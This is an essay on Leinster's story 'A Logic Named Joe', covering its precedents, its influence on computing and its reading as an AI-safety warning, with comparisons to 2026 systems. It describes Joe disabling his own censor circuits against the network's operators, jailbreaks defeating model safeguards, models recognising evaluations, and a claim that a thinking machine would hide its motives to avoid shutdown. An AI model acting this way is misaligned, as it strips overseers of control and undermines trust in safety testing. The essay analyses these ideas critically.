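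Forster described video calls and total dependence on a machine thirty-seven years before Leinster. He also took the dependence further, since his Machine breaks down and the people who rely on it die. Leinster's technician fears something similar when he refuses to shut down the tank. But Forster's Vashti has to look up which button to press, whereas a logic answers the question itself.

The other precedents are plans for libraries. In the late 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", an encyclopedia of all human knowledge on microfilm, and tried to raise money for a foundation to manage it. Vannevar Bush described a microfilm desk in *The Atlantic* in July 1945, and it became much more famous among computer scientists.

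Bernstein argued at a hypertext conference in 2010 that Leinster's prediction was more astonishing than Bush's. He considered Bush's essay a popular science article that got some things wrong and failed to credit earlier work, especially Emanuel Goldberg's, which Bush knew. Leinster understood that everyone would want such a machine, not just scholars and scientists.

Bernstein suggests a political reason why researchers still cite Bush. Hypertext had roots in the radical culture of the 1960s and 1970s, which embarrassed the field during the Reagan years. Bush had run military research and advised President Roosevelt, so he made a respectable ancestor. That may be part of the reason, but Bush's essay also described a feature that researchers needed and that Leinster's story lacks. A user of Bush's desk could join one document to another and follow the resulting trail later, much as people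 follow links on the Web.

Leinster was original mainly in how he combined earlier ideas. Twain and Forster had imagined networks without a searchable library, and Bush had imagined a searchable library on one person's desk. Leinster put the library on a network, added a machine that answers questions, and made the system as ordinary as a telephone.

### Whether the story influenced anyone who built computers

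Swedin and Ferro found no direct influence from the story on the people who built computers. The Computer History Museum says such influences are generally hard to find, and that it is much easier to find scientists who first came to love science through fiction.

Other works did influence the people who developed these technologies. Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse and linked documents in 1968, read Bush's essay in 1945 and later credited it as an influence. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Tim Berners-Lee has named Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a 1960s story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious, as one of the sources of his idea for the Web. The encyclopedia also says that William Gibson's picture of "cyberspace" influenced many of the people who designed the internet in later years.

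People who build computers sometimes credit stories they have read, so the lack of any such credit for Leinster's story is slight evidence that it didn't influence them. It may still have done so, because it appeared in a leading magazine and twice on national radio, and a young engineer could easily have enjoyed it and forgotten where the idea came from. But the available evidence suggests that engineers developed the home computer and the internet without help from Leinster's forecast.

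## The story as a warning about AI misuse and failed safeguards

Reviewers treated "A Logic Named Joe" as a story about a dangerous computer well before anyone connected it with modern AI. In a 1998 review of a collection of Leinster's fiction, the American book review magazine Kirkus Reviews called it "the first computer-paranoia yarn". The characters trust their machines completely, even after a screen has explained how to murder someone with pea soup, so "paranoia" is an odd word for the story.

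In 2016 most readers still took the story to be about the internet. Gizmodo attributed the danger to Joe's "giving us too much information" and pointed out that he never tries to wipe out the human race. DS106's *Internet and Infidelity Response to A Logic Named Joe* (2016), a post on the blog of a digital storytelling course, described the logics as a search engine "with a hint of artificial intelligence thrown in". The post also noted that Leinster takes care to show that Joe isn't evil, and that Joe causes all the trouble by giving people what they want. Most later interpretations of the story as a warning about AI depend on that observation.

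The Scanalyst post credits Leinster with foreseeing an "existential risk to civilisation" from rogue information systems. That is less of an exaggeration than it sounds, since the narrator thinks the fate of civilization "hung in the balance" while he was driving around worrying about Laurine. The post also credits Leinster with foreseeing a clever youth who gets around the censorship, but there is no such person in the story. Joe blocks the censor circuits himself while the Korlanovitch children are out for a drive, and the teenagers in town only benefit from the result. The phrase might be a joke about Joe, who was one day old at the time, but a reader who doesn't know the story will imagine a human hacker and miss the most unusual part of the plot.

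In April 2019, the British Library published the story in *Menace of the Machine*, an anthology of older fiction about AI edited by Ashley (2019). The publisher's description refers to an AI "governing what we now know as an internet" that wreaks havoc after removing all censorship. But Joe is a faulty household appliance that doesn't govern anything, and the network's real managers don't know he exists. According to Williams, in a review also headed *Menace of the Machine*, the editor's introduction starts with the current debate about AI and then traces such worries back to early nineteenth-century fears that machines would take people's jobs. Even when reading it in an anthology with this theme, Ford, in *Review of 'Menace of the Machine'*, valued the story for anticipating the internet but didn't enjoy its style.

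Few named writers have developed the AI reading, even since chatbots became common. Jim Beall, a nuclear engineer, gave it a paragraph in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He writes that computers in early science fiction were only an indirect threat, and he calls Leinster's story an "almost prescient" example because the logics answer "society-destabilizing questions". He gets some details wrong. Joe changes the relays in the tank so that each logic can combine facts from many data plates; he doesn't pool the processing power of millions of logics, as Beall claims. Beall also lists new weapons of mass destruction among the answers, but Leinster only shows people asking about weapons.

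The other support comes mostly from anonymous sources. One popular online encyclopedia used to describe the story as a prediction of networked personal computers and their drawbacks. Its newer text adds artificial intelligence and misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers or users want. In an undated forum thread, *Failing to predict at all things like home computers*, one commenter credits Leinster with "an accidentally emerging AI". Another replies that the pulps printed so many different stories that a reader could find a match for almost any invention. That objection also applies to the AI reading. If the story is useful as a warning, it must be because it gives a good account of how things go wrong, whether or not Leinster foresaw anything.

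### Bad users, a broken filter or a machine without judgment

People who call the story a warning about AI may mean that people misuse the answers, that a filter fails, or that the machine helps without any judgment about whom it is helping or with what. Each of these faults would need a different remedy.

The story is easy to read as a warning about misuse, in which a person uses a system's help to do harm. Someone on Mason Street asks how to get rid of a torso that somebody left in his cellar. Robbers ask for plans, burglars ask for tools, and the Superior Men want weapons. Joe does not share any of these aims and would help plan dinners just as readily. This is what Beall means by an indirect threat, and it also fits Gizmodo's summary.

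Misuse can't explain why the trouble started on a Sunday afternoon, since the same people had the same grudges and the same logics on Saturday. It also can't explain the worst invasion of privacy in the story. Laurine asks only how to find an old boyfriend, which is a normal thing to ask, and Joe, unasked, exposes a whole town's secrets as a step towards answering her.

The broken filter explains other events in the story. Until Joe interferes, the censor blocks apparently work, and the maintenance men expect one to appear when they ask how to get rid of a wife. Once the blocks are gone, teenagers learn "what comes after the bees an' flowers", and wives learn what their husbands have been doing. Repairing the censor circuits would have stopped most of this.

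It would have done much less to stop the questions that threatened everybody. A censor designed to block questions about murder and explosives would probably have let the preacher and the back-to-nature group ask theirs, and the answers they wanted could have changed life for everyone on earth. Leinster never explains how the censor circuits recognize a forbidden question, so they may have been more sophisticated than this. But nobody could have written a rule in advance against the preacher's transmitter, because nobody knew such a thing was possible.

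The third fault, helpfulness without judgment, accounts for more of the plot than the other two. The narrator explains that working out a good way to poison somebody's wife was "only different in degree" from working out a cube root or a bank balance, because each is just "gettin' the answer to a question". That seems to be true for Joe, who removes the censor circuits because he sees anything that gets in the way of answering as a defect in the service.

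Joe's misalignment is fairly mild. The Logics Company wanted its machines to answer questions well and also to refuse some of them. Joe pursues the first aim energetically and treats the second as an obstacle. He doesn't want power, and he never refuses a user anything. He overrides only the people who run the network. Jack Williamson's humanoids, who take away people's kitchen knives for their own good, have nearly the opposite fault.

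On Sunday, the logics' answers turned into plans, and nothing was left in the system to decide which plans to hand out. Leinster later wrote that Joe lacked "discrimination", which points to the same gap. The narrator's simpler diagnosis is that "too many answers" were being given to too many questions, but the number can't be what matters, since logics had been answering everybody's questions for years and people liked it.

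Joe's lack of judgment starts the trouble, but the users do most of the damage. The censor circuits matter because the company relied on them for all the judgment its machines lacked. A logic that could distinguish a request for help with a murder from a math problem would have been much safer when those circuits failed. Even that logic might have helped the preacher, because he was sincere and broke no law.

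### The case for letting Joe answer

Some readers will think that Joe was right to remove the censorship. The Computer History Museum connects the story to a long dispute over the internet, in which many people argue that all information should be freely accessible and others believe that some of it is very dangerous. Much in Leinster's story supports the argument for free access.

The notice on the screen says only that public policy forbids the service, without giving a reason, and nobody in the story mentions a way to appeal. Some of what the censors hold back is ordinary sex education. The restriction on the anthropological film must have been a joke even in 1946. A woman who asks whether her husband Oswald is faithful gets a true answer about her own marriage. Many modern readers would take Joe's side in all these cases and wonder who gave a company and its technicians the right to decide.

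Many of Joe's answers, like the poison in the shoe polish and the boy's counterfeiting device, weren't available anywhere before he produced them. The usual defense of free information therefore doesn't cover them, because it assumes that the facts are already available and that a ban would inconvenience honest people while barely slowing down anyone else. Campbell made much the same argument to the army about "Deadline". Even if people have a right to read what others have discovered, that right doesn't obviously extend to having a machine discover new ways to kill someone.

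New knowledge can also be very useful, however. The method for making vacuum tubes that need no heat came from the same process as the poison. So did a way to turn one metal into another, which uses so much power that it pays only for radium. A rule that logics may only repeat what is on the data plates would have prevented the murders and lost all of this as well. (One of the discoveries is simply wrong. A logic designs a perpetual motion machine in which the random jostling of molecules turns tiny wheels, and physicists have shown that such wheels would jiggle back and forth without ever doing useful work.)

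A better argument for openness is that Joe would help the police as readily as the robbers. If the service can find a man with an unlisted number, it can probably find out who robbed a bank. Leinster never shows a detective asking Joe for help, and some of the robberies are never solved, apparently because the police don't use Joe as the criminals do. After a year with Joe, a town might have adjusted by installing better locks and finding a way to test soup for shoe polish.

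That might well have worked against burglars, but not against the preacher, because his transmitter had to succeed only once and nobody would have known to look for it. Defenders have to survive the first attack and then have time to ask their own questions. This is a good reason to restrict answers that could harm everyone at once. Leinster's censors treat teenagers' questions about sex as the same kind of problem, though it's a poor reason to keep teenagers ignorant.

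### Comparing Joe with the AI systems of 2026

The comparison with real systems is weakest on uplift, which is how much a system improves a person's ability to do something beyond what existing tools allow. Leinster gives a figure for it, fifty-four robberies above the usual number, but doesn't say whether experienced robbers were getting more done or bank customers were trying robbery for the first time. Everyone in the story who follows the computer's instructions succeeds. A fourteen-year-old builds the best counterfeiting device in the world, and another boy builds a machine that seems to reach through extra dimensions.

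Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether real instructions work this well. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the ordinary internet. Both groups attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, chosen to resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either.

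Those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The trial does show how much Leinster left out. Joe's poisoner only has to stir shoe polish into soup, but laboratory work takes practice, and a beginner with a perfect recipe can still contaminate the sample.

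Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with existing kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

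Anthropic's distinction between existing and novel weapons resembles the difference between Leinster's data plates and Joe's service. The technicians could block the plates on high explosives because somebody had already put those facts there. The soup is novel as a kind of answer, though killing one wife is far below the scale of harm that Anthropic has in mind. Machines now help to make new discoveries, and in 2023 Beall was already listing scientific hypotheses that no human had considered among the signs of AI progress.

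Users get past the safeguards on AI models, sometimes within days of a release, as the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. In Leinster's town, no user gets past the censor blocks until a machine inside the network removes them.

Shutting down a dangerous system is sometimes easier today than it was for the technicians at the tank. Schneier describes one such case. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using it. The company couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut the model off for everyone. The case shows that a company can withdraw a public AI system quickly if it knows which one to stop. Leinster's technicians never knew that. But Fable's users had had little time to become dependent on it, and they could turn to other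 models. Leinster's technician was talking about a single system that people had relied on for years. His refusal to shut it down would look more reasonable in a country whose banks and hospitals all ran on one model.

A model that people can download is even harder to stop. There is only one copy of Joe, so the narrator can end the crisis by carrying him down to a car. Once a company has published a model's files, anyone may have a copy at home.

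Joe compares most favorably with today's systems on honesty. He tells a stranger his own address because logics "can't lie". But Beall says a machine that could really think would almost certainly hide its motives to avoid being turned off.

Present systems can be less reliable than Joe without being that cunning. Researchers have found that language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some have generated text during a test saying that someone seemed to be testing them. This makes good behavior during a test weaker evidence of how a model behaves the rest of the time. Recognizing a test isn't the same as lying, though, and many tests are so artificial that a capable model could hardly fail to recognize them.

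Leinster's narrator wonders whether Joe hid his difference from the factory inspectors. He later disguises a test as a request for help with "highly necessary work", and a machine good at spotting tests might have sent him to the wrong house.
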